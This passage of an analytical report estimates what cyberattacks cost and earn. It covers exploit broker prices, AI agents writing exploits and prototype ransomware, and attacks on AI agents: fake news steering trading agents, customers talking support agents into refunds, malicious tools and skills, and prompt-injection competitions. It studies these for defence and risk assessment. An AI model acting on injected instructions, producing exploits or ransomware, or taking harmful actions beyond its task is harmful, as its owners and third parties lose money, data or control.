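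*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, uses this case to show that brokers pay far less than they advertise. The comparison is weaker than it looks because brokers reserve their highest offers for complete sets of exploits, and Williams sold components. His goods were also stolen, which may have hurt his bargaining position. In addition, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, gives a price of "up to $4 million" in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Even that is far below his employer's loss, estimated at $35 million in Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026).

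### What sets the price

An exploit is worth more if it reaches valuable targets that are hard to reach any other way. In 2012 *Forbes* published estimates of $5,000–30,000 for an exploit against Adobe Reader, a common document viewer, and $100,000–250,000 for one against the iPhone. Popularity alone can't explain the iPhone's higher price, since Adobe Reader was popular too. The top price for the iPhone has since risen 28-fold, if Crowdfense's offer is comparable. Phones have become much harder to break into, and an attacker now usually needs several exploits that work together.

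Buyers also care whether an exploit works on their particular targets. In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller had a Linux exploit, for which one US government agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a specific version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. The wide range of prices also shows how little buyers and sellers knew about the going rate.

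Exclusive exploits cost more, because each additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack and get the flaw fixed. Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, show that it paid $39,000 to $45,000 for exploits the seller could also sell to others, and $80,500 and $95,000 for two exclusive ones. These exploits were for different programs, so exclusivity may explain only part of the price difference.

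The last consideration is how long the exploit will keep working. Ellis cites a 2017 RAND study in which flaws typically stayed secret for almost seven years. RAND put the chance that someone else would find the same flaw at about 6% a year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put it at nearly 13% in a study of public bug reports. At the lower rate, a flaw has about a 74% chance of going five years without anyone else finding it, and at the higher rate about 51%. Brokers often spread their payments over several months, which can protect the buyer if the flaw doesn't last.

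Exploits also need maintenance, because updates to the target can break them. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million phone exploit that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. After three years, its owner would have spent more on maintaining the exploit than on buying it.

Criminals can rarely match what governments pay, so a very cheap exploit deserves suspicion. In April 2026 a seller on a criminal market asked $900–3,000 for a shared copy of an iPhone exploit, or $17,000 for exclusive rights, according to the listing in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The exploit broker Crowdfense was offering up to 400 times as much. By Herley and Florêncio's reasoning, the exploit probably didn't work as described.

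### Most flaws go unused

Criminals often don't need an expensive exploit. Ellis points out that a ransomware gang will use stolen passwords or an old flaw if they provide the same access. This helps explain why attackers ignore most known flaws. In an early example, Allodi and colleagues observed that web attackers used about 100 out of 50,000.

More recent counts are higher but still small. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws grew by 245 entries in 2025, by Ellis's count, and 94 of those flaws dated from earlier years. VulnCheck, a security firm that sells information about exploited flaws, estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, so the true share must be higher.

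VulnCheck's share stayed nearly constant in a year when the number of recorded flaws more than doubled to over 100,000, a rise that the firm attributes mostly to AI. At a rate of 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 dangerous ones, up from fewer than 700 a year earlier. Defenders can still ignore most flaws, but they have about twice as many dangerous ones to fix.

They also have less time. Ellis cites figures from the security company Mandiant in which the average time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 32 days in earlier years to five days in 2024.

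### Has AI made exploits cheaper?

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, predicts that AI will destroy the market for exploits by making them a cheap commodity. The post gives no prices, and the available prices don't yet show this. Crowdfense's highest public offer was $3 million in 2023, and its offer for an iPhone exploit was $7 million in both 2024 and 2026.

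However, price lists are a slow and crude guide to exploit prices. Operation Zero's chief executive said in 2023 that his competitors were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them. The lists also mainly cover phones, browsers and other well-defended products. AI may already have made exploits for obscure programs much cheaper, but hardly anyone publishes prices for those.

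There is better evidence that AI has reduced the cost of producing some exploits. Ellis cites CVE-Genie, an AI system that reproduced 51% of a set of recently published flaws at a cost of $2.77 per flaw. A criminal who can do this doesn't need to buy an exploit, so the saving would not appear in market prices.

Lower exploit prices wouldn't necessarily make attacks cheaper. Software makers also use AI to find flaws, and Google's Big Sleep found one in the widely used database program SQLite that attackers were apparently preparing to exploit. If exploits stop working sooner, buyers will pay less for each one but need to replace them more often. An exploit that costs half as much but lasts a quarter as long costs twice as much per day of use.

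### From spam to agents

Payment systems could be a choke point for attacks on agents as well, at least when agents pay by card or bank transfer. Defenders may have an advantage they lacked against spam, because the owner of a robbed agent will complain to the bank as soon as she notices, whereas spammers' customers wanted the pills and usually had no reason to dispute the charge. This protection disappears if the agent can send cryptocurrency. The history of ransomware suggests that criminals will target agents that can do so if card payments become too difficult.

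The division of labour among criminals should also carry over to attacks on agents. A criminal who works out how to hijack purchasing agents can hire money mules and buy email lists from people who already serve other criminals. But Storm's owners seem to have run their own pharmacy campaign because hiring others cost too much. Early attackers of agents may have to do most of the work themselves for the same reason. Specialists will have little reason to sell tools for attacking agents until enough criminals make money from such attacks.

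Spam's success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on AI agents will succeed. The Storm botnet's emails reached millions of different people, nearly all of whom ignored them. Copies of the same agent are much more alike than people are, so text that fools one copy may fool a large share of the others until the company that runs them updates them all.

An attack technique can exist for decades before criminals use it on a large scale. Thomas and colleagues date the first widespread viruses to the early 1980s and the first network worms to the late 1980s, but a large market for profit-driven attacks developed only in the 2000s. Before online shopping, banking and advertising, an infected computer usually gave its attacker little to sell. Attacks on agents may spread faster, since some agents can already spend money and criminals already have markets for what they steal.

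## Experiments on the cost of attacks carried out by AI

Since 2025, researchers have let AI models carry out parts of real attacks on old data, test machines and copies of financial systems, and have recorded the cost. The victims in these experiments don't own agents, but the results help estimate the fixed and marginal costs in the break-even calculation for attacks on agents.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so researchers can state the cost of using AI in an attack almost to the cent. The researchers rarely count their own working hours, though a criminal would have to do the same work or pay someone to do it.

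### Searching stolen email

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues published several trials alongside their economic model. In one, they acted as an attacker who has broken into a company and wants to know what its email is worth. They searched half a million messages from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed.

A standard tool for detecting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, but more than 30% of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found over 600 for $60 to $100, with fewer than 5% false alarms. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents. People emailed passwords much more often in 2002 than now, so the same search of a modern inbox would find fewer, and each would cost more to find.

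The cost of a secret depends mostly on how much worthless material the model has to read to find it:

| Material searched | Model cost | What turned up | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 emails | $60–100 | Over 600 passwords | 10–17 cents |
| 680 recordings of business calls and meetings | $15 | 3 clearly incriminating conversations | $5 |
| 1 million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 images with sensitive financial information | Over $800 |

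Finding material for blackmail was also expensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out from an employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. No cheaper model could do this reliably, and running Claude on everyone's emails would have cost several thousand dollars. The attacker would still have had to persuade the man to pay.

Carlini and colleagues also had a model operate a bank's website as a logged-in customer, and it made a $500 transfer for about $3 in fees. But the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so a real thief would have failed at that point, no matter how cheap the model was.

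### Flaws in little-used software

Another trial tested whether AI could make software with few users worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Running the model cost $270, and it reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. That comes to about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per severe one.

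They concluded that the attack probably wouldn't be profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for similar flaws, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people should be worth far less. But an attacker with a severe flaw in an extension with 1,000 users would need to make only nine cents per user to recover $90.

Labour is the bigger obstacle. The models of early 2025 couldn't confirm these flaws themselves, and 35 of the 54 reports were wrong. If each report took someone an hour to check, at $50 an hour, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. This weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that a model's mistakes hardly matter to criminals, because mistakes are cheap only if a machine can also filter them out.

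One advantage of neglected software for attackers is that an exploit could keep working for years. When the researchers warned the extensions' developers, only one replied and fixed the flaw.

### Ransomware at 70 cents a run

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets a language model make the decisions once it is on a victim's computer. The model searches for valuable files, writes code to lock, copy or destroy them, and composes a ransom note that mentions the victim's documents. One run used 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimate would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's rates. A criminal who runs an open model on their own hardware would pay no such fee.

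Raz and colleagues argue that this will make smaller victims worth attacking, because a gang no longer needs skilled staff for each one. But the prototype covers only the middle of the crime. It starts on a computer the attacker has already infected and stops when the ransom note appears, before anyone has negotiated or paid.

At the prices Thomas and colleagues reported in 2015, access to an infected computer in the US or UK would add 10 to 18 cents, bringing the attacker's cost to at most 88 cents per victim. If one victim in 1,000 paid, the attacker would have to keep $880 from each payment to break even. That is much less than the ransoms gangs demand from companies, but a lot for someone with a cheap laptop to pay.

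Using a cheaper model can also produce faulty ransomware. Of the two models that Raz and colleagues tested, the larger always wrote the encryption code correctly, while the smaller followed the specification in only one of eight working attacks. An attacker could correct for most of the smaller model's errors, but a few could make files unrecoverable, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore their files.

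### Paying for exploits in tokens

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes asking agents to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The six tasks had different goals and protections. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Together, the two agents wrote more than 40 different exploits.

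Most tasks took less than an hour, and Heelan limited each run to 30 million tokens, or about $30 with Opus. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest task in just over three hours for $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once, so the solution cost him about $150 in total.

Heelan expects that a group's ability to produce exploits will soon depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He says this requires that the agent can try out ideas without human help and that it has a quick and accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. Writing exploits meets both conditions, since the agent can run its exploit on its own copy of the software and see whether it works.

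Breaking into a company's network is different because the attacker can't rehearse it. A wrong move may alert the defenders, who can throw the attacker out and end the operation. Buying more tokens doesn't help much if a single mistake ends the attack. Heelan says he can conclude less about this kind of work from his experiments. He suggests watching for companies that successfully sell agents to manage production servers without supervision, since a mistake in that job can also be impossible to undo.

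QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Four months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published results for Chrome's engine in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 41 flaws that Google had already fixed, and the model gained full control of the program in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same setup.

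The agents in that test received the code of each fix, which reveals much about the flaw. The result therefore applies best to attackers who exploit a published flaw before people install the update. It doesn't show that someone with a few hundred dollars can produce the kind of secret Chrome exploit for which Crowdfense offers up to $3 million.

### Stealing simulated money

These experiments all measure the cost of an attack, but not what it would earn. With smart contracts, researchers can measure both. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and moves assets automatically. Its code and balance are usually public, so researchers can copy the ledger, let an agent attack the copy, and measure how much it steals. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that thefts are also often instant and irreversible.

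In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, used this method to create SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. An agent has an hour to find the flaw in each contract and steal the funds. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and stole $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Some models' training data may have included reports of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. The three best models robbed 19 of these contracts and took up to $4.6 million.

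None of these sums can be called a profit, because every contract in the set was known to have a flaw. A real thief has to search through contracts that mostly have none. To find out whether this would pay, Xiao and colleagues pointed agents at 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The cheaper agent, based on GPT-5, found two:

| | Whole scan | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $3,476 | $1,738 |
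| Simulated takings | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

The attack made money, but only a 6% return on the fees.

### Why failed searches cost so much

Each contract cost an average of $1.22 to scan. At that price, the two successful runs cost about $2.44, and the 2,847 failures cost more than $3,470. The general rule is

cost per flaw found = cost per search ÷ share of searches that succeed

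With one success in about 1,400 searches, a $1.22 search turns into a $1,738 flaw.

A thief can therefore gain a lot by skipping hopeless targets. If a cheap check could rule out half the contracts without missing either flaw, the profit would rise from $218 to $1,956. Xiao and colleagues had already used a few simple filters to narrow their list from 9.4 million contracts, and they expect attackers to find better filters.

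They also expect the cost to fall as models improve. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. But that figure comes from successful runs, which accounted for almost none of the scan's cost. A thief would benefit more from a model that stops sooner on secure contracts or finds flaws that current models miss.

### Two flaws, most of the money

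Two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million that models took from the newer contracts in SCONE-bench. The other 17 flaws brought in about $22,000 each on average.

These two flaws weren't especially hard to exploit. Xiao and colleagues compared the amount taken with several measures of difficulty, such as code complexity, and found no meaningful correlation. The amount depended on how much money the contract held when it was attacked, and a few contracts held far more than the rest.

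Skill did affect how much money the models took using the same flaw. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited the most valuable flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus took $3.5 million, because Opus looked for every pool of money that the flaw affected. A benchmark that counted only successes would have scored them equally. The $3.5 million was about 95% of everything Opus took from the newer contracts.

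A thief can't count on a find like that. The two flaws from the live scan were worth less than $2,000 on average, and someone with a small budget could run out of money long before reaching a valuable contract. The same pattern helps defenders, who can protect most of the money by thoroughly checking a small number of contracts.

### Doubling times and later scores

Xiao and colleagues reported that the amount the best models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues updated the test with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited more recently. Mythos Preview took $35 million from these contracts, about 75% more than the next best model.

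The update says takings doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for those since. It attributes the 1.1 months to the original report, which says 1.3, and doesn't explain the difference. The reason could be that the update covers only Anthropic's models and uses different contracts. Over a year, takings would grow about 600-fold if they doubled every 1.3 months and about 1,900-fold if they doubled every 1.1 months.

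Extending either trend would be unwise. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 flaws, so a better model could beat its score only by taking more from each contract. The totals also depend so much on a few high-value contracts that adding or removing one could change the growth rate considerably.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported more scores in June, based on 200 past thefts from the same public collection that SCONE-bench draws on. An agent using GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or $478 in all. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, took $44.7 million at a total cost of about $74, so attackers evidently don't need the most expensive model.

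The return of more than 100,000 times the cost came from a test in which Huang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw each contract had and which part of the code it was in. This was a sensible way to test skill at writing exploits, but it removed the search, which made up nearly the whole cost of Xiao and colleagues' scan. In a separate test without these hints, the best agent identified the flaw correctly in 37.5% of cases, even though every contract had one. Scores were 12 to 16 percentage points lower for thefts from 2025 onwards, which the models are less likely to have read about.

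### Earning money honestly

The same skills can earn bounties. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws in real software for which companies or foundations had paid between $10 and $30,485. Eight agents tried to find the flaws and, in a separate task, to repair them. Each agent had up to three attempts. The table shows what several of them would have earned and what their tokens cost.

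| Agent | Finding: bounties | Finding: cost | Repairing: bounties | Repairing: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3-high) | $3,720 | $123 | $14,152 | $45 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o4-mini) | $2,400 | $70 | $14,422 | $21 |
| Claude Code | $1,350 | $185 | $13,862 | $82 |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7) | $1,025 | $203 | $11,285 | $66 |
| Custom agent (o3-high) | $0 | $368 | $3,216 | $298 |
| All eight agents | $9,700 | $1,174 | $69,508 | $623 |

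The agent that was best at finding flaws earned 30 times what it cost, even though it found only five of the 40. The SCONE-bench scan barely broke even. Much of the difference comes from the choice of software, because every program in BountyBench contained a flaw that someone had already been paid to report. If only one program in 30 had contained such a flaw, the agent would have made no profit. The last row also counts the same bounty several times when several agents earned it, which couldn't happen in reality.

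Agents did much better at repairs, partly because they received a description of the flaw. Three of them repaired about 90% of the flaws for less than $3 each. But Zhang and colleagues' tests may have missed some repairs that broke other parts of the program, which can be a serious problem. In CyberChainBench, one agent stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly always by making the contract useless to honest customers. The best agent produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases. Even a good repair protects nobody until the software's owner installs it, and many owners have a backlog.

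Zhang and colleagues also had the agents write exploits, but they didn't estimate how much a criminal could have earned from them. BountyBench therefore can't show whether finding flaws earns more through crime or through legitimate work.

### Thieves and bounty hunters

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an agent called A1 and tested it on 36 past thefts from smart contracts, using six models. All 432 runs together cost $335. A1 found a working exploit for 26 of the contracts and took $9.33 million in simulation, of which $8.59 million (92%) came from one contract.

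They then asked who would profit if thieves and bounty hunters both used A1 to scan new contracts. In their model, each side has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. The expected profit per scan is

thief: ρV/2 − c

bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount a thief could take, b is the bounty as a fraction of V, and c is the cost of a scan. Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, a scan costs $3 and a bounty is 10% of V. The thief then breaks even when V is $6,000, and the bounty hunter when V is $60,000. Scanning contracts that hold $30,000 would therefore be profitable for a thief but not for a bounty hunter.

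The gap can widen over time because a thief who takes $100,000 can pay for another 33,000 scans, while someone who reports the same flaw for a bounty can pay for 3,300.

The factor of ten holds only if thieves keep everything they take. With a cash-out share of k, a thief's break-even value becomes 2c/(kρ). A thief who keeps 30% needs $20,000, and one who keeps 10% needs $60,000, the same as the bounty hunter. Thieves have the advantage only while their cash-out share is larger than the share the bounty pays. With cryptocurrency they probably have an advantage, but by less than a factor of ten. Larger bounties or more difficult laundering would narrow the gap equally well.

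The model also leaves out the contract's owner, who has more at stake than a bounty hunter and only one contract to scan. Suppose a contract has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that a thief will find. A $3 scan that would reveal the flaw is worthwhile for the owner if the contract holds more than $3,000, which is half the thief's break-even value. Owners should run the scan before launching the contract, because many contracts can't be changed afterwards.

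If a flawed contract is already in use, defenders need to act quickly. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often A1 would have produced an exploit before the real attack. With the best model, the chance was 46.5% if A1 started as soon as the flaw appeared and 21% if it started a week later. The fall reported in their abstract, from 86–89% to 6–21%, is much steeper because the higher figures are only the chance that A1 finishes running in time, while the lower ones also require it to find the flaw.

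### What the simulations leave out

A simulated attacker doesn't have to compete with other hackers. In Xiao and colleagues' scan, a real attacker used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000, four days after the agent had found it. An anonymous hacker emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners. A criminal who had run the same scan a little later might have found nothing left to steal. Even with a 50% chance of reaching each flaw first, the criminal could expect to take only $1,847, which is less than the $3,476 paid in fees.

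Simulated money also needs no laundering. Nobody can reverse the theft, but anyone can trace stolen coins on a public ledger, so a thief has to hide their origin before spending them. The thief would have to keep 94% of the stolen money to break even on the scan, and anyone who helped launder it would probably want more than the remaining 6%.

Thieves also risk arrest. If a criminal would pay $100,000 to avoid a prison sentence, a one-in-900 chance of being caught for each theft cancels out a profit of $109. The profit from a richer contract can outweigh a much higher risk of arrest, but a theft of several million dollars also gives the police and the victims more reason to look for the thief.

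The simulations understate attackers' costs in smaller ways too. SCONE-bench gives each agent a million units of cryptocurrency to start with, whereas a real thief may have to borrow the money for an attack. The $3,476 also excludes the labour of building the agent.

Most other targets don't make their value public. Xiao and colleagues had 23,500 contracts left before their last filter, which removed those with less than $1,000 within reach. Without public balances, they would have had to scan all 23,500, which would have cost almost $29,000. A criminal who attacks AI agents usually faces this problem. The design firm doesn't publish its agent's spending limit, so an attacker has to spend the same amount trying to fool the agent whether it can pay $20 or $20,000.

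## Experiments on the profit from attacking agents

Most experiments on attacks against AI agents report only how often the attack works. A few also report what the attack costs or how much the victim loses, but hardly any measure how much the attacker would profit. In some cases, the published figures are enough for a rough estimate of that profit.

### Fake news for trading agents

Some brokers now let customers connect AI agents that buy and sell shares for them. These agents read the news, so a false report can lead them to trade with their owners' money without anyone breaking into an account. *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, tests an attacker who can only post on public channels that the agents read.

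The researchers built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, and recorded about 10,000 of its decisions on 15 US stocks. False news changed the decision in 62% of runs, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed it in 14%. Two false reports of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks. Training an agent to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's job is to act on news.

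To see how much money was at stake, the researchers ran the agent on two months of real share prices. It had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each post containing false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock and cost less than a cent to write.

That $16,000 buys shares that belong to the victim, so none of it goes to the attacker. After a sustained campaign of good news, victims were on average $1,309 richer than they would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. After a campaign of bad news, they were $309 poorer.

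An attacker could profit by front-running, which here means buying the stock before posting the false report and selling once the agents' orders have raised the price. The researchers didn't test this. They estimate that one agent's order for a thinly traded stock would be worth $5–20 to a front-runner, or roughly $10, and less for the larger companies in their experiment. At $10 per agent, the attacker's income would be:

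| Agents that act on the post | Stock they buy | Attacker's income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.6 million | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $160 million | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $16 billion | $10 million |

The table counts only agents that read the post and act on it. The researchers also mixed 12 of their most effective stories into ordinary headlines, and four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46–72% of trials. If 60% of the agents reading a feed changed their decisions, a feed with 10,000 agents would bring the attacker $60,000.

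The income also depends on whether the agents trade at the same moment. A gain of $10 on $16,000 is about 0.06%. If the effect of each order faded before the next one arrived, the attacker would have to sell the agents $1.6 million of stock to make $1,000 from 100 of them. If all 100 orders arrived together and their effects added up, the price would rise by about 6%, and the attacker could make the same $1,000 with $16,000 of stock. The last row of the table is unrealistic in either case, because few thinly traded companies have $16 billion of shares and other investors would start selling long before the agents had bought that much.

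A front-runner would need about 2,000 agents to act on the same post to cover the invented fixed cost of $20,000 from the earlier break-even calculation. The front-runner would also need capital and a brokerage account. The attacker in the study has neither, so it would earn nothing from the trade. A front-runner who did have an account would leave the broker with a record of who bought the stock just before the false report.

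Owners can reduce the attacker's income even if their agents still act on false news. Limiting how much an agent may trade on a single report would shrink the orders the front-runner depends on. The researchers also tried dividing the decision among several agents. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9% when three analysts reported separately to a fourth agent that combined their views for the trader, but only to 74% when the analysts debated one another instead.

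### Refunds the company doesn't owe

Customers can attack a company's agent openly, by talking it into a refund or discount. In December 2025, *Language Model Agents Under Attack* reported how five models responded to 100 manipulative customer messages in ten lines of business. Attacks on airline support worked more than half the time. The rate was about 28% for hotels, 13–17% for banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines, and 2–6% for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. Adjusted rates also varied by model, from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

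A dishonest customer can keep almost all the money, because the company sends it to them directly and they need no money mule. If an airline refund is worth $200 and an attempt works 56% of the time, each attempt earns $112 on average for a few minutes' typing. But the attack is hard to repeat on a large scale, because every attempt needs a booking in somebody's name, and the airline can ban that person or demand the money back. These losses may therefore come from many customers who each cheat once or twice, rather than from organized criminals.

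An agent that is harder to manipulate can be the more profitable target. If a bank's agent could waive a $1,000 fee and a hotel's agent a $100 fee, an attempt on the bank's agent would be worth about $150 to the attacker and an attempt on the hotel's agent $28, even though the hotel's agent is easier to manipulate.

The study doesn't include any amounts of money, and its agents had no payment tools. Two language models judged from the agent's first reply whether the attack had worked. In practice, a company might refuse to honour the agent's promise, but a customer could also keep arguing after the agent refuses.

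### Running up the bill

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., January 2026) describes an attacker who controls an outside tool that an agent uses. The tool gives the right answer only after getting the agent to call it several times and write a lot of useless text. In tests on six models, the agent still completed the task in 76–96% of cases.

In the most extreme case, the agent wrote 658 times as much text as usual, about 57,000 tokens instead of 87. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost of the task from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. One person might never notice, but a company that handles 10,000 such tasks a day would lose about $5,700 a day.

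The attacker normally gets none of this money, which goes to the company that supplies the model, or towards electricity and hardware if the victim runs its own model. The attacker could profit through extortion if the victim would pay to stop the attack. However, a victim who receives a ransom demand knows to look for a problem and can then disconnect the tool. Extortion works only if the victim can't find the cause or can't manage without the tool.

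A business rival has a better reason to attack, because customers might leave a company whose agents became slow and expensive. In the experiment, the attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same computers. The rival would earn money from ordinary sales, so it would have nothing to launder. It would also benefit from going undetected, and the monitoring systems that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged less than 3% of the attacks.

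The attack could also make money if the tool's owner charges for each call. At one cent per call, an agent that makes six calls instead of one brings in an extra five cents. Limits on calls or tokens would cap this income, though the researchers found that the attack usually continued until it reached the limit.

### Malicious skills

Many agents can use "skills", add-on packages of code and written instructions that people download from online marketplaces. In *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (June 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested skills whose code is harmless when a marketplace checks it. The skills' written instructions later lead the agent to make the code harmful.

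The researchers tried to produce 12 kinds of harmful behaviour with five models. Average success rates ranged from 19% to 44%. The table gives the results for two of the models on half of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Possible income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting credentials | 36% | 12% | Use or sale of the credentials |
| Sending private data to the attacker | 20% | 0% | Fraud, sale or extortion |
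| Taking over the main processor | 64% | 4% | Free computing |
| Taking over the graphics processor | 66% | 10% | Free computing |
| Deleting files | 32% | 46% | None without extortion |
| Slowing the agent down | 80% | 82% | None without extortion or rivalry |

Six of the 12 behaviours give the attacker something to use or sell: the four in the top rows, plus misuse of paid online services and a second way of stealing files. On average, these six succeeded 42% of the time with GPT-5 and 5% with Sonnet 4.6. The averages over all 12 behaviours were 44% and 19%, which understates the difference between the models for an attacker seeking profit. Each figure for these models comes from only 50 skills, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

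Attackers have put malicious skills on real marketplaces, but Chen and colleagues don't estimate what such an attacker would spend or earn. An attacker can copy an existing skill and edit its instructions, so the main cost may be getting people to install the edited copy.

Another behaviour, downloading a further program from the internet, succeeded 42% of the time with GPT-5. If 1,000 people used the skill, the attacker could gain control of about 420 computers. At 2015 prices for infected computers in the US and UK, access to all of them would sell for only $42–76. The attacker would make much more if even one belonged to a programmer whose agent held the keys to a company's cloud account.

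In a test with one model, preventing the agent from changing or copying a skill's code stopped the attack completely, and all 300 harmless skills in the test still worked. Telling the agent not to change skills only halved the attack's success rate. But locking the code doesn't help if it was malicious from the start.

### One injection, many victims

People who use the same AI product share a model and often the developer's instructions. An attacker can therefore buy a subscription, rehearse a large part of the attack on their own copy of the agent, and use whatever works against other customers. Someone breaking into a company's network can't rehearse as much of the attack.

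*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents based on 13 models and hide the attack from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, although the participants' time was probably worth more than the prizes.

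Reusing a working injection is much easier than finding one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

In the invented baseline, 1% of attempts succeed, and the attacker must target 36,400 agents to break even. With a reusable injection that works half the time, that number falls to about 670. But the number of thefts needed to break even falls only from 364 to 334, because the attacker still keeps $60 from each theft and has to recover $20,000. A reusable injection therefore does little to reduce the number of money mules the attacker needs.

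A success rate of 50% is also optimistic because the competitors could read the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The reruns repeated the same task, whereas two design firms may use the same agent with different tools and for different tasks.

Injections work much less often when they aren't written for a particular agent and task. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested skills, collected injections from live websites and tried them on seven agents. The unchanged injections worked on 0.5–4% of tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports similar rates of 0.6–4.2%.

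*BrowseSafe++* then tested an automated attacker that could revise each injection up to 63 times, using the agent's responses as feedback. The attacker eventually succeeded on 31% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65% with GPT-5.5, and 79–95% with the other five models. An attacker can do something similar by practising on their own copy of the agent, but has to guess what other users will ask their agents to do.

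The success rate also depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. With Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 8% when the agent had to change something outside the conversation. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Steering the design firm's owner towards a particular printer requires only a changed answer, whereas paying a false bill requires an action. If other costs were equal, a thief attacking Sonnet 5 would have to keep about five times as much from each success as someone who sells recommendations to make the same profit.

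### Other models and other tasks

An attacker can reach more people if an injection also works on competing products. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by trying 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

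Attackers may therefore do better to develop their attacks on the most resistant model. At the competition's success rates, finding an attack that worked took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra attempts cost little if software makes them, and the resulting attack is useful against many more agents. This advantage may be smaller than the competition suggests, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another.

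Some injections also work for many different tasks. One template in the competition succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models, with only small changes. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), produced an injection that worked on 33–58% of the harmful behaviours tested, depending on the model.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 injections that people had written to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message. Some of these attacks also worked on other kinds of agent, with success rates of 37% on simple coding tasks and 28–45% on file management. The researchers adapted some of the wording to the new tasks, which takes an attacker very little effort.

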